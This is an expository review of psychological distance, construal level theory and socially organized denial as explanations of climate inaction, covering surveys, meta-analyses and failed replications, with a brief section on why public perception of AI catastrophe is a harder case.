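# Psychological Distance and Socially Organized Denial: From Climate Change to AI Catastrophe

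## Why people who accept climate change may do little about it

Psychological distance, a concept from psychology, is how far an event feels from oneself, one's location and the present. Sociologists use the term socially organized denial for the way a community ignores disturbing information through conversation, habit and shared norms. Researchers have used both ideas to try to explain why many people who accept that climate change is real and serious, and who worry about it, do little about it.

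*Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), a survey of 1,068 American adults conducted in April 2026 by the climate communication centres of Yale and George Mason universities, found that 66% were at least somewhat worried about global warming. Yet 69% said they rarely or never discussed it with family and friends, so at least 35% must have been both worried and mostly silent. Only 29% said they had bought something in the past year to reward a company for cutting its contribution to warming. *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change* (Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2012) noted a similar gap in Britain and across Europe, where concern was high but many people did not live sustainably.

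### The information-deficit model

A natural first guess is that people do little about climate change because they lack information, and would do more if they had it. The geographer Harriet Bulkeley named this the information-deficit model. In *We Don't Really Want to Know* (2006), the sociologist Kari Marie Norgaard traced the assumption through research from the 1990s. Psychologists had found that people confused global warming with the hole in the ozone layer or understood it as air pollution in general, and several argued that correcting these misunderstandings would lead more people to take precautions.

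Many people did lack basic knowledge about climate change. In a 2001 survey of fifteen countries that Norgaard cites, Mexicans were the most likely to name the burning of fossil fuels as the main cause of warming, but only 26% of them did so, compared with 15% of Americans. Some knowledge is also necessary, since a person who thinks the climate is not changing has no reason to act.

But the model does not explain why people who already know about climate change do little about it. Norgaard's main objection is that a significant number of people understand that warming is happening, express concern, and still carry on as before, so a lack of information is not what holds them back. She adds that the essential facts are few. Rising carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases cause most of the warming, and burning fossil fuels is the largest source of the carbon dioxide. She asks why people might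 not have learned even this much.

She also points out that between 1989 and 2001 the share of Norwegians who were "very much worried" about global warming fell from 40% to under 10%, while the scientific consensus was growing stronger. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the public may not hear that scientists agree, and a fall in worry doesn't measure what people know. Experiments give the objection firmer support. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025) compares many strategies for changing behaviour and reports that giving people feedback on their own carbon footprints, a strategy that the US Environmental Protection Agency and the World Wildlife Fund both promote, did not change what they did.

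### Two rival explanations and a dissent

One explanation for why people accept climate change but do little about it is that the threat feels far away. They may believe the science but remain unmoved because it seems to concern other countries, later generations or a future that may not arrive. According to Spence and colleagues, this would matter because acting on climate change requires sacrifices now for a remote and uncertain reward. The idea draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. If distance is the obstacle, communicators should present the threat as local, soon and likely to affect people like the audience, a strategy known as proximising. *Climate Change From a Distance* (2019) cites several studies in which people who felt climate change was more distant were also less concerned about it, which gives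 some support to the first step of the argument.

The other explanation is social. Norgaard spent a year in a rural Norwegian community where residents knew about climate change and found it troubling, but kept it out of everyday life. In her account, people ignore this kind of problem collectively. Every community has norms of attention, unwritten rules about what it is normal to notice, think about and discuss. Norgaard, in *Climate Change in the Age of Numbing*, takes this point from the sociologist Eviatar Zerubavel, who argued that people learn from those around them what to disregard, and then come to see it as irrelevant. She also ties these habits to material interests. Norway's prosperity depends on oil, and not dwelling on the consequences of oil helps to keep that prosperity undisturbed. On this view, the threat need not feel distant. People may avoid thinking about it precisely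 because it feels close, and they could avoid a more vivid account of local harm for the same reason.

Psychological distance and shared inattention can both explain inaction, even in the same person. If distance is the main obstacle, people who already feel that climate change is near should be more willing to act. If the main obstacle is shared inattention, whether they act will depend largely on whether anyone around them talks about the problem or does anything about it.

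Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reject the premise of the first explanation. After systematically examining the literature, they concluded in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* that most people see climate change as happening now and close by, that those who see it as distant do not necessarily do less, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. But another review, *Cognition in Climate Change*, still counts perceived distance among the main barriers to climate-friendly behaviour. Even if the critics are right, the social explanation needs its own evidence.

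### The four dimensions of psychological distance

Trope and Liberman (2010), in *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, define psychological distance as egocentric, measured from the self, here and now. An event can be distant along four dimensions: time (when it happens), space (where), social distance (to whom) and hypotheticality (whether it happens at all).

Climate change can seem distant in time, in space and socially. Someone who expects serious harm only for people not yet born sees it as distant in time, and a resident of Britain who thinks the damage will be worse on other continents sees it as distant in space. Social distance is the separation between oneself and other people. People show it when they rate the risk to society as higher than the risk to themselves, as respondents did in several studies that Spence and colleagues review.

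Hypotheticality is how unlikely or uncertain an event seems. In one survey that Spence and colleagues cite, about 40% of the British public agreed that scientists cannot usefully forecast something as complex and uncertain as the climate. This dimension is harder to define than the other three, because a person may doubt that the climate is changing, that humans are the cause, that scientists agree, or that anyone can foresee how bad the effects will be. Spence and colleagues complain that commentators use "scepticism" and "uncertainty" interchangeably, and note that the real scientific uncertainty is perhaps greatest about impacts. Somebody who is sure that humans are warming the planet can therefore reasonably be unsure what will follow.

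People in rich northern countries who expect the worst effects of climate change to fall on poorer, southern ones may well be correct, and those poorer countries also have fewer resources to cope. So a feeling of distance is not always a mistake, and a communicator may have to say something less accurate than what the audience already believes to remove it.

### Three kinds of denial

In *States of Denial*, the sociologist Stanley Cohen (2001) examined how people and governments react to knowledge of atrocities and suffering. He used "denial" for a much wider range of responses than the usual sense of rejecting the science, and he sorted denials by what the person denies.

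Literal denial is the claim that something did not happen or is not true. One example is a government insisting that there was no massacre. Norgaard's climate example is oil companies claiming that the climate is not changing.

In interpretive denial, a person accepts the facts but gives them a different meaning, often by changing the words used to describe them. Cohen's examples include officials who call a forced expulsion a "transfer of populations". Similarly, someone might accept that temperatures have reached record highs but interpret them as normal variation in the weather.

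In implicatory denial, people accept the facts and what they mean, but deny or play down the psychological, political or moral implications that would usually follow. Cohen gives the example of a witness to a mugging on the underground who sees what is happening but disclaims any responsibility to step in. People in this position typically say that someone else will deal with it, or ask what an ordinary person can do. Norgaard places the residents of the Norwegian community she studied in this category. They believed that the climate was changing and said that it concerned them, but lived as though they did not know.

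Cohen did not think that every such response was dishonest or wrong. He pointed out that it may be foolish to intervene in a mugging, and that there may be nothing one person can do about death squads in another country. The charge of implicatory denial is fair only when people know what they could and should do and have the means to do it. This condition is hard to apply to climate change because one household's emissions make almost no difference to the global total. A person who says "I can't do anything about it" could be rationalising or could be right about their own emissions. The charge is easier to justify when it concerns politics and conversation, where ordinary people can at least raise the subject.

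Cohen also distinguished personal denial from shared, organized denial. Norgaard combined the two distinctions, treating the failure to draw consequences from climate science as something a community maintains in its everyday interactions.

### Belief, concern, intention and behaviour

Much of the disagreement about what motivates people arises because studies use "engagement" or "action" to refer to different things. Four outcomes need to be distinguished. Belief is accepting that the climate is changing, that humans are causing it or that it is a threat. Concern is how much someone worries about it. Intention is what people say they will do, or are willing to do, and behaviour is what they do.

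Belief in climate change is easier to obtain than worry about it, worry is easier to obtain than an intention to act, and action is the hardest to obtain. People can say that they believe in climate change or intend to act on it without giving anything up, whereas acting takes time, money or effort. Belief may be necessary for the other steps, but many people stop at belief or worry.

An intervention can strengthen people's belief in climate change without getting them to do more about it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers asked participants about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to share climate information on social media. Participants could also do a tedious task, screening pages of numbers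 for particular combinations, and the project paid for a tree to be planted for each page they completed. The intervention that made climate change feel closer strengthened belief the most, though only by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. None of the eleven got people to complete more pages than a control group that had read a literary text.

Reducing distance appears to work if judged only by the belief scores, but not if judged only by the tree results. Even careful measures can fail to fit neatly into one category. One of the belief questions in this experiment asked whether climate change "poses a serious threat to humanity", and an answer to that is close to an expression of concern. Support for a carbon tax fits none of the four categories neatly, since a person can favour a policy without intending to do anything for it.

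The survey by Spence and colleagues measured concern about climate change and preparedness to act, which is an intention rather than an action. A link between either measure and how distant climate change feels would not show whether people who feel it is near use less energy or press their governments harder.

### Why AI catastrophe is a harder case

AI catastrophe here means human extinction, or a comparably severe and lasting disaster, caused by advanced AI. Both explanations might well apply to it, since people may feel that it is remote or avoid talking about it, but researchers have less to check those responses against than they do with climate change. Thermometers record the warming, and scientists overwhelmingly agree on its cause. An AI catastrophe has never happened, and experts disagree about how likely one is.

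This makes hypotheticality much harder to interpret. A person who calls an AI catastrophe improbable may be expressing a vague sense of remoteness or a considered estimate that some experts share. The term "denial" is also harder to apply. Cohen observed that, strictly speaking, accusing someone of denial assumes that they know what they claim not to know. Nobody knows that an AI catastrophe is coming, so a person who thinks it very unlikely and lives accordingly may be wrong but is not necessarily in denial. Someone who considers the danger serious and changes nothing is more like Norgaard's Norwegians, though it still matters whether that person could have done anything useful.

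## Construal level theory and what it predicts

Construal level theory does not predict that people will do more about a threat because it feels near, although communicators often use the theory to justify trying to make climate change feel closer. A large international project has also found little sign of the basic effect the theory describes.

### How distance should change thinking

The idea that perceived distance can predict behaviour predates construal level theory. *Climate Change From a Distance* traces it to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who thought that behaviour depends on the distances and forces people perceive between themselves and other things. In *Temporal Construal* (2003), Trope and Liberman added a claim about how people think. They proposed that the further in the future an event is, the more people represent it by a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence,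 and the less by concrete, incidental details. They later made the same claim for space, social distance and hypotheticality.

A construal is a mental representation, and its level is how abstract it is. Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction*, give the example of a slice of pie. A person can think of it as homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust, which is a low-level construal, or just as dessert, which is a high-level construal that keeps only what is central.

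According to Soderberg and colleagues, people think more abstractly about distant things because it is useful to do so. A request to "play a CD" makes sense only where people have CDs, whereas "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere. Someone thinking about next year, another country or a stranger cannot know most of the details, so an abstract description is more likely to hold true.

Abstraction then affects what people base their judgments on. Trope and Liberman count an option's desirability (how good the outcome would be) as a high-level feature and its feasibility (how easy it is to carry out) as a low-level one. Likewise, why to do something is a more abstract question than how to do it. *Abstract Mindsets Increase Believability of Spatially Distant Online Messages* applies this to being environmentally friendly, which a person can think of concretely, as saving water or cycling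 instead of driving, or abstractly, as making the world a better place. Values such as protecting nature are abstract because they apply across many situations. Distance should therefore bring people's choices closer to their values, while nearness should make them pay more attention to cost, effort and practical detail.

In an experiment that Soderberg and colleagues describe, Todorov, Goren and Trope (2007) asked people how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns. The campaigns differed in how likely they were to go ahead, and some offered especially desirable things while others were especially easy to take part in. When campaigns were less likely to go ahead, people were more willing to sign up for the desirable ones and less willing to sign up for the easy ones.

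### The founding experiments

In 1998, Liberman and Trope published the first test of the link between distance and abstraction. They asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday activities, either tomorrow or next year. For each activity, participants chose between two descriptions from a questionnaire called the Behavior Identification Form. For "locking a door", the concrete description was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". Each person's score was the number of abstract descriptions they chose.

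People who imagined next year chose more of them. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026) calculates the difference as d = 0.92, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 1.66. Here d is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With only 32 participants, the estimate was very imprecise, and the data were compatible with anything from a small effect to a very large one.

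Fujita and colleagues (2006) used the same questionnaire to test distance in space. They asked 68 students in New York to imagine that they had moved into a new apartment, either just under 3 miles away or over 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles, and were doing 13 of the activities there. The students who imagined Los Angeles chose more abstract descriptions (d = 0.55).

To study hypotheticality, Wakslak and colleagues (2006) told participants that they had either a 95% or a 5% chance of having to take a test later in the session. The test involved identifying objects from fragments of a picture, which requires abstracting a whole from scattered pieces. On the practice items, people who thought the full test was unlikely showed more of this kind of abstraction.

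These experiments measured how people described locking a door or perceived a fragmented picture, not whether they did more about a problem.

### Why feeling near need not lead to action

The theory predicts that when an event feels near, people give more weight to feasibility relative to other considerations. This makes them more likely to act when acting is easy and less likely when it is hard. Someone might promise to join a march next year because they believe in the cause, then stay home on the day because it is raining and the train is expensive.

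Goal-setting theory, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed, gives nearness a more helpful role. It holds that people try harder with a specific, demanding goal than with a vague one such as "do your best". Near sub-goals can also help people make progress towards a distant goal, partly by showing them how they are doing. On this theory, a household that wants to use less electricity should do better by aiming to use 10% less this month than by resolving to help the climate by 2050.

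The two theories can both be right because construal level theory is about what people prefer or choose, whereas goal-setting theory is about how hard they work at a goal they have already accepted. A monthly target gives someone who does not care about saving electricity no reason to save it. Evidence that near goals raise effort therefore does not show that a climate threat will motivate people more if it feels near.

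An example shows how the predictions of construal level theory depend on the person. Suppose that two people read about a flood and then say how willing they are to pay more for energy in order to cut emissions. One has strong environmental values (8 out of 10) and the other has weak ones (2 out of 10). Both find the higher price moderately affordable, so feasibility is 5 out of 10 for each. A simple way to express the theory is:

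willingness = w × values + (1 − w) × feasibility

Here w is the weight a person gives to values, and it should be larger when the flood is remote. The theory does not supply numbers, but for illustration, w could be 0.7 for a flood on another continent and 0.3 for one in the reader's own town.

| | Remote flood story | Local flood story |
|---|---|---|
| Person with strong environmental values | 7.1 | 5.9 |
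| Person with weak environmental values | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Average | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The local story makes the person with strong values less willing to pay and the person with weak values more willing. The average stays the same, so comparing only the averages would suggest that distance had no effect. To test the prediction properly, researchers have to measure values beforehand and check whether they predict willingness to pay better after the remote story than after the local one. Adrian Brügger and colleagues have run climate experiments of roughly this kind.

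The local story does change average willingness if the action becomes easier or harder. With feasibility at 8, it raises the average from 5.9 to 7.1, and with feasibility at 2, it lowers the average from 4.1 to 2.9. If the theory is right, communicators should use local stories to ask for something easy and remote ones to ask people to make a sacrifice for a principle.

A nearby flood would change how abstractly people think, but it might also threaten their houses or frighten them, and they might act for those reasons. So if a local story increased action, that would not by itself confirm construal level theory. Distance also may not dampen every feeling equally. *Emotion Regulation by Psychological Distance and Level of Abstraction* proposes that the effect of distance on an emotion depends on whether the emotion comes from a concrete or an abstract appraisal of the situation.

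### Whether the four dimensions move together

In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance*, Trope and Liberman claim that the four dimensions are cognitively related. People measure all four from themselves, so an event in a faraway place should also seem further off in time, less likely, and more of a concern for other people. *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* adds that distance and abstraction influence each other, so thinking about something abstractly can make it feel further away.

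If the dimensions of psychological distance are linked, communicators could move a threat closer on one dimension and it would also feel closer on the others. An event could also seem less likely merely because it was far off in time, which could affect the probabilities people state.

Trope and Liberman make a separate claim that each dimension has a similar effect on abstraction. Soderberg and colleagues compared the four dimensions in their meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, and found no significant difference between their effects. But similar effects don't show that people who perceive one kind of distance also perceive the others. Only surveys of people's perceptions can settle whether those who see climate change as remote in place also see it as remote in time.

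### What the published studies showed

For years the evidence looked strong. Soderberg and colleagues gathered 267 experiments from 106 papers on abstraction and its effects on judgment and behaviour. In the 125 studies of abstraction, the average effect was 0.475 standard deviations. Laboratories with ties to Trope and Liberman did not get larger effects than independent ones, and the effects had not shrunk over time.

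An average of published studies can overstate an effect if researchers don't publish the studies that fail to find it. Soderberg and colleagues checked whether small studies with small effects were missing from the literature. To correct for the gap, they added hypothetical studies until the pattern of results looked symmetrical, which took 39 studies and lowered the estimate to 0.299. They still thought the original estimate was reasonable. They argued that real differences between studies can produce the same lopsided pattern, and that unreliable questionnaires would have made the original estimate too low.

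Later work has weakened that defence. Alison Ledgerwood, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, later wrote with two colleagues that it had probably overestimated the effect. Calderon and colleagues report that Maier and colleagues (2024), in an unpublished preprint, reanalysed the same data with a newer correction for bias and found an average effect close to zero. Maier and colleagues also found far more positive results in the literature than studies of that size should have produced, even if the effect were real.

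The near-zero figure should be treated with some caution, because this kind of correction can pull a real effect towards zero, especially when the studies differ a lot from one another. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* makes this warning, which carries some weight because the blog is critical of the theory. Its *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had already concluded that the large literature contained no credible evidence for construal level effects. Statistical corrections of a biased literature depend heavily on their assumptions, and new experiments with large samples are a better test.

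### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Early replications gave mixed results. Eyal, Liberman and Trope reported in 2008 that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when it is distant, but Gong and Medin (2012) found the reverse. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* then reported four larger studies. Temporal distance had no systematic effect, but social distance had the effect that Eyal and colleagues had reported. *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation* (McCarthy, 2018) repeated a 2011 experiment on how distance shapes impressions of other people, using several laboratories. Calderon and colleagues list this replication among those whose results were either non-significant or in the wrong direction.

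The evidence for hypotheticality was weak from the start. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) closely repeated two of the experiments by Wakslak and colleagues, with 115 and 120 participants where the originals had 20 and 34. Neither replication found the effect.

The best independent evidence for the theory concerns time. *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, by Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, reports a study of students at one Californian university, with a preregistered analysis. The students entered the date one day or one year ahead, imagined their life at that point for a minute, and then completed the Behavior Identification Form. Among the 485 students left after exclusions, those who imagined life a year ahead chose an average of 13.9 abstract descriptions out of 25, compared with 12.6 for those who imagined the next day (d = 0.276). But the paper also lists an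 unpublished 2009 study by Bar-Anan, with 897 participants, in which the difference went the other way.

*Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, presented at the 2025 conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS), also describes a broader check. Researchers randomly selected 20 published studies and repeated each with a sample 2.5 times as large as the original. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation below 0.10 (a d of about 0.2 or less). This is only a conference abstract, but the random selection prevented the researchers from deliberately picking the weakest studies.

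### The international replication project

Calderon and colleagues organised the largest test so far. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories collected usable data from 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions. Each person took part in one of four experiments, one for each dimension, in either the near or the distant condition. The outcome was again the number of abstract descriptions chosen on the Behavior Identification Form. For time and space, the team repeated the founding experiments of 1998 and 2006 as closely as it could. It found no suitable original experiments for social distance or hypotheticality, so it adapted the designs used for time and space.

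| Dimension | Near and distant conditions | Original effect (d) | New effect (d) and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Just outside the home city; a distant city in the same country | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social distance | A person similar to oneself; a dissimilar person | No direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
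| Hypotheticality | A friend with a 95% chance of moving house; one with a 5% chance | No direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only distance in time had an effect that was in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was 9% of the original size. People who imagined next year chose, on average, about 0.3 more abstract descriptions out of 19. The effect appeared in five of the 19 activities and was reversed in another five.

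The result for social distance, which seems to contradict the theory, came from a fault in the questionnaire. Calderon and colleagues found that people see the abstract descriptions as more flattering than the concrete ones, and participants chose flattering descriptions for the person who resembled them. After they corrected for this, the effect of social distance was close to zero (d = 0.006), and the effect of time rose slightly, to 0.12.

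Small samples cannot explain the failure, because each of the four experiments had a better than 99.9% chance of detecting even a small effect of 0.2. The median experiment in the earlier literature had 70 participants, and a typical one could reliably detect only effects of about 0.68 or more, over eight times the effect the project found for temporal distance. When studies are that small, only an overestimate is likely to reach statistical significance, and journals mostly publish significant results.

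Two commentaries in the same journal dispute what the project proved. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* defends the theory and blames the project's methods, citing inattentive participants, people answering in a non-native language, translations that changed the meaning, and weak or confusing ways of creating distance. It also reanalyzes some of the data and adds a new replication, and reports an effect of time in both.

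Some of these complaints have a basis. About 17% of participants incorrectly answered a question about the distance they had just imagined. The project also tested whether the conditions felt near or far by asking people about an experiment they had not taken part in. Their answers show that "next year" feels further off than "tomorrow", but not that participants in the experiment kept the distance in mind as they answered. Still, when the people who failed the question were removed, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08, although its interval then just included zero. Poor translations should have made the results vary between languages, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign of such variation.

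The project's dependence on one questionnaire is a more serious limit, because the form covers the difference between why and how but not other kinds of abstraction, such as grouping things into broad or narrow categories. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, the other commentary, also raises design and measurement problems, and asks researchers to stop treating such results as a simple success or failure for a theory. That is reasonable advice about scientific method, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to build a campaign on the theory, who needs to know when the effect occurs. Calderon and colleagues argue that a theory this broad and influential should specify those conditions.

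On present evidence, imagining a more distant time probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, at least when they concentrate on it as the Californian students did. The case that spatial distance and hypotheticality have the same effect is much weaker, and these experiments give little reason to think that all four dimensions work alike.

The project did not test whether distance affects judgments and choices directly, and many published studies report that it does. Calderon and colleagues ask how such a small change in abstraction could produce such large effects. Either the reported effects are inflated too, or distance works through something else, such as fear or self-interest. So a story about a local flood might still change what people do about climate change, but construal level theory gives little reason to expect it.

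## Surveys of how distant people think climate change is

Making climate change feel closer can only help if people think it is far away. In recent surveys from Britain, China, Sweden and Brazil, most people said its effects had already begun. People generally expect it to harm others more than themselves, though. Those who see climate change as closer worry about it more, but they are only somewhat more willing to act. Part of the difference between them and those who see it as more distant may come from whether people believe climate change is real.

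### The British survey of 2010

Spence and colleagues carried out the first survey to cover all four dimensions of distance from climate change. The polling company Ipsos MORI interviewed 1,822 people aged 15 and over across Britain between January and March 2010. Interviewers filled quotas for gender, age and working status in each area, so the sample resembled the population on those traits but was not random. Newspapers had been reporting a row over climate scientists' emails that winter, which may have made some people more doubtful than usual.

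Two statements covered distance in space and two covered social distance.

| Statement about climate change | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My local area is likely to be affected | 52.6% | 30% |
| It will mostly affect areas far away from here | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| It is likely to have a big impact on people like me | 44.6% | 32.3% |
| It will mostly affect developing countries | 45.8% | 36.1% |

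Asked when Britain would start feeling the effects of climate change, 41% of respondents said it already was, and very few thought the effects were more than 50 years away or would never come. Only about a quarter were uncertain whether climate change was happening, but 70% agreed that its effects were uncertain.

So even in 2010, more people saw climate change as near than as distant on most of these questions. They could also expect harm in Britain and worse harm in poorer countries without contradicting themselves.

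The survey also gives some evidence on whether the four dimensions move together, as construal level theory predicts. People who thought their own area would escape the effects of climate change also tended to think that people like them would escape (a correlation of 0.55, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none) and that the effects were further off in time (0.46). But the belief that developing countries would suffer most was almost unrelated to how far off people thought the effects were, how uncertain they were about climate change, or whether they expected it to affect people like them. The correlations that do appear may have a simpler cause than the theory suggests. As Spence and colleagues point out, someone who expects very large impacts will naturally expect them to reach their own town and people like them.

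### From distance to concern to willingness

Spence and colleagues measured concern with three questions, about climate change in general, its effects on the respondent and its effects on society. They then used regression to estimate how well each measure of distance predicted concern when the others were held constant. Together, the distance measures explained about 54% of the variance in concern across respondents.

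Willingness to act was harder to predict. The researchers measured it with one statement, "I am prepared to greatly reduce my energy use to help tackle climate change." The distance measures explained only 18% of the variance in people's answers, and adding concern raised this to 24%.

They next examined whether concern could account for the link between distance and preparedness, which is called a mediation analysis. They combined nine answers into a single distance score and estimated how the three things were related:

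- People who scored one point higher on distance scored 0.727 points lower on concern.
- Among people with the same distance score, those who scored one point higher on concern scored 0.596 points higher on preparedness.
- Multiplying the two gives the indirect path, the part of the link that runs through concern: −0.727 × 0.596 ≈ −0.433.
- Among people with the same level of concern, those who scored one point higher on distance scored 0.140 points lower on preparedness. This is the direct path.
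- Adding the two paths gives the total: −0.433 − 0.140 = −0.573.

Two people whose psychological distance scores are one point apart would typically differ by 0.57 points on the five-point preparedness scale, but by only 0.14 points if they were equally concerned. Concern therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the link between distance and preparedness.

Respondents answered all the questions in a single interview, so the survey cannot establish that bringing climate change closer would make people more concerned, or that their concern would then make them act. Worry could instead make people notice signs of climate change near home, and people who don't want to use less energy could persuade themselves that the problem is remote. The indirect and direct paths would add up to the total whichever attitude came first, because of how the regressions work.

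Some of the questions about distance also overlap with those about concern. Someone who expects a big impact on people like them (a distance question) will almost inevitably say they are concerned about the effects on themselves (a concern question).

### Distance or disbelief?

Four of the nine answers in the distance score were about scepticism: whether climate change is happening, whether humans cause it, whether scientists agree that they do, and whether people exaggerate its seriousness. Only the first clearly fits hypotheticality. A person who blamed recent floods in their own street on natural climate change would score as more distant because of their view of the cause.

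The most obvious problem is the question about exaggeration, because someone who thinks people exaggerate the seriousness of climate change will probably not be very concerned about it. A link between that answer and low concern is therefore weak evidence about distance. The researchers also left out the statement that the effects are uncertain, because answers to it did not correlate strongly enough with the other doubts. As a result, the score included distrust of climate science but not a kind of uncertainty that many scientists share.

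Disbelief probably doesn't fully explain why people who see climate change as distant are less concerned about it. In the regression for concern, the sceptical answers formed a separate scale, which was the strongest predictor. But among equally sceptical people, those who expected effects soon, in their own area or on people like them were still more concerned. This comparison cannot fully separate distance from disbelief, because disbelief also affects answers to the questions about distance. Someone who thinks the climate is not changing will say that their area is safe and that Britain will never feel the effects.

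A campaign story about local flooding might correct someone's belief that climate damage will all happen abroad, but it gives people who think the flooding is natural no new reason to cut emissions.

### Why seeing developing countries as hit hardest went with more willingness

One result went against the idea that distance discourages action. Respondents who thought climate change would mostly affect developing countries were slightly more prepared to reduce their energy use, even after the researchers controlled for concern. This belief did not predict how concerned they were.

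Spence and colleagues suggest that thinking about distant countries may help people act on their core values, as construal level theory predicts. But their survey measured neither values nor how abstractly people were thinking, so it cannot test this. A simpler possibility is that people who expect poorer countries to suffer most feel some responsibility towards them.

The effect was also small. People who differed by one standard deviation in this belief, a typical difference, differed on average by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in preparedness. It is still a reason for campaigners to keep some stories about harm abroad rather than replace them all with stories about harm at home.

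### The Australian surveys

Spence and colleagues relied on construal level theory without measuring construal level. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, Susie Wang and colleagues (2019) measured construal level separately from distance in two online surveys of Australian adults, one of 217 people in 2014 and one of 216 in 2016. A survey company recruited both samples to be roughly representative in age, gender and income.

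The researchers measured abstract thinking with the Behavior Identification Form, the questionnaire from the founding experiments, and with questions that asked people to estimate a range. For example, they told people that the average shower in a study of 100 households used 62 litres of water, then asked for the most and least that a single shower might use. They treated a wider range as a sign of more abstract thinking.

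In 2014, neither measure was related to how distant people felt climate change was. In 2016, the researchers added environmental activities to the form, and people who felt closer to climate change chose more abstract descriptions, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The wording may explain some of this. For example, the abstract description of taking public transport was "traveling in an energy efficient way", which would appeal to anyone who cares about the environment. But the same pattern appeared, more weakly, for everyday activities unrelated to the environment.

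These results count against the theory, but not decisively. The two measures of abstract thinking were unrelated to each other, so at least one may not have measured it properly.

The four dimensions appear more or less closely related depending on how the questions are asked. Wang and colleagues expanded the British questions into a scale of 18 agree-or-disagree statements. In 2014, scores for the four dimensions were very closely related, with correlations from 0.76 to 0.89. But some statements combined two dimensions, such as one that said climate change would not alter the respondent's life or their family's lives "anytime soon". When people placed climate change on a separate slider for each kind of distance, the correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.62. On the sliders, most people put climate change close in time and likelihood but further away in space and from people like themselves.

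Disbelief was again hard to separate from distance. The correlation between the 18-statement scale and a separate measure of scepticism was 0.79 in 2014 and 0.74 in 2016. Removing the statements about hypotheticality would probably not separate the two, because the scores for all four dimensions were closely related.

Distance had a weaker and less consistent link with willingness to act. In both surveys, people who felt more distant from climate change said they were less likely to give up time, money, effort or social relationships for the environment, with correlations of −0.50 in 2014 and −0.30 in 2016. After the researchers accounted for scepticism, age, politics and other differences, distance still predicted willingness in 2014 but not in 2016.

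They also asked people to choose between five national climate policies, ranging from no cut in emissions at no cost to a 25% cut that would lower national income by $1,200 per person. In both surveys, scepticism predicted which policy people chose, and distance did not improve the prediction once scepticism was included. People's general tendency to consider the future consequences of their actions predicted their willingness to make sacrifices better than how distant they felt climate change was.

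Wang and colleagues measured actual behaviour only in their third study, an experiment with 319 students. Each student received $10 and could give any amount of it to a conservation charity. Those who felt more distant from climate change gave less, but the correlation was only −0.22, so felt distance accounted for about 5% of the variance in donations. Wang and colleagues also tried to change how distant the students felt, but did not succeed.

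### Perceived nearness since 2010

The 2010 survey is now a poor guide to British public opinion. When Ipsos (2022) repeated the question about when Britain would start feeling the effects of climate change, 72% said it already was, compared with 41% in 2010. Concern also rose, from 71% to 84%, but it had been 82% in 2005, so most of that increase reversed an earlier fall.

The Centre for Climate Change and Social Transformations' *Public perceptions of climate change and policy action*, which covers 2020 to 2023, found similar views in other countries. In the UK, 73% of people said that the effects of climate change had already begun, as did 61% in China, 65% in Sweden and 87% in Brazil. A later British survey, in the University of Leeds' *A public mandate for climate change adaptation in the UK*, found that 69% said so, which suggests that the rise had levelled off. These polls support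 the argument by van Valkengoed and colleagues that most people do not see climate change as remote.

Support for climate policy can fall even when most people think the effects have begun. King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies*, a survey of 4,027 people in August 2025, found that support had dropped in a year for several measures, including higher taxes on frequent flyers and subsidies for electric cars. Hot weather does not guarantee growing concern either. Ipsos' *3 in 4 Britons (74%) concerned about climate change today* (2026) followed a summer of heatwaves, but the 74% it found was ten points lower than in July 2022. Differences in how Ipsos ran the two polls could explain some of the gap.

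Americans are more divided. In the April 2026 survey by the Yale and George Mason climate communication centres, 47% thought that global warming was harming people in the United States "right now", and 46% said they had personally experienced its effects. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally*, a poll of 1,126 adults in December 2025, found that 47% expected to see catastrophic effects of climate change in their lifetime, including 73% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans. Both groups live in the same country, so a gap this large probably reflects their beliefs about climate change more than their actual distance from its effects.

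The wording of a question can also change how near climate change appears. The European Commission's *Citizen support for climate action* describes a 2025 survey for the European Union in which 38% of people felt personally exposed to environmental and climate risks. The European Environment Agency's *Overheated and underprepared* reports another 2025 survey, in which four out of five people had experienced at least one "climate-related impact" in the previous five years. The second survey listed specific experiences, including heat, flooding, strong wind and mosquito or tick bites. A person can report a mosquito bite without connecting it to climate change or feeling at risk.

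### The gap between personal and societal risk

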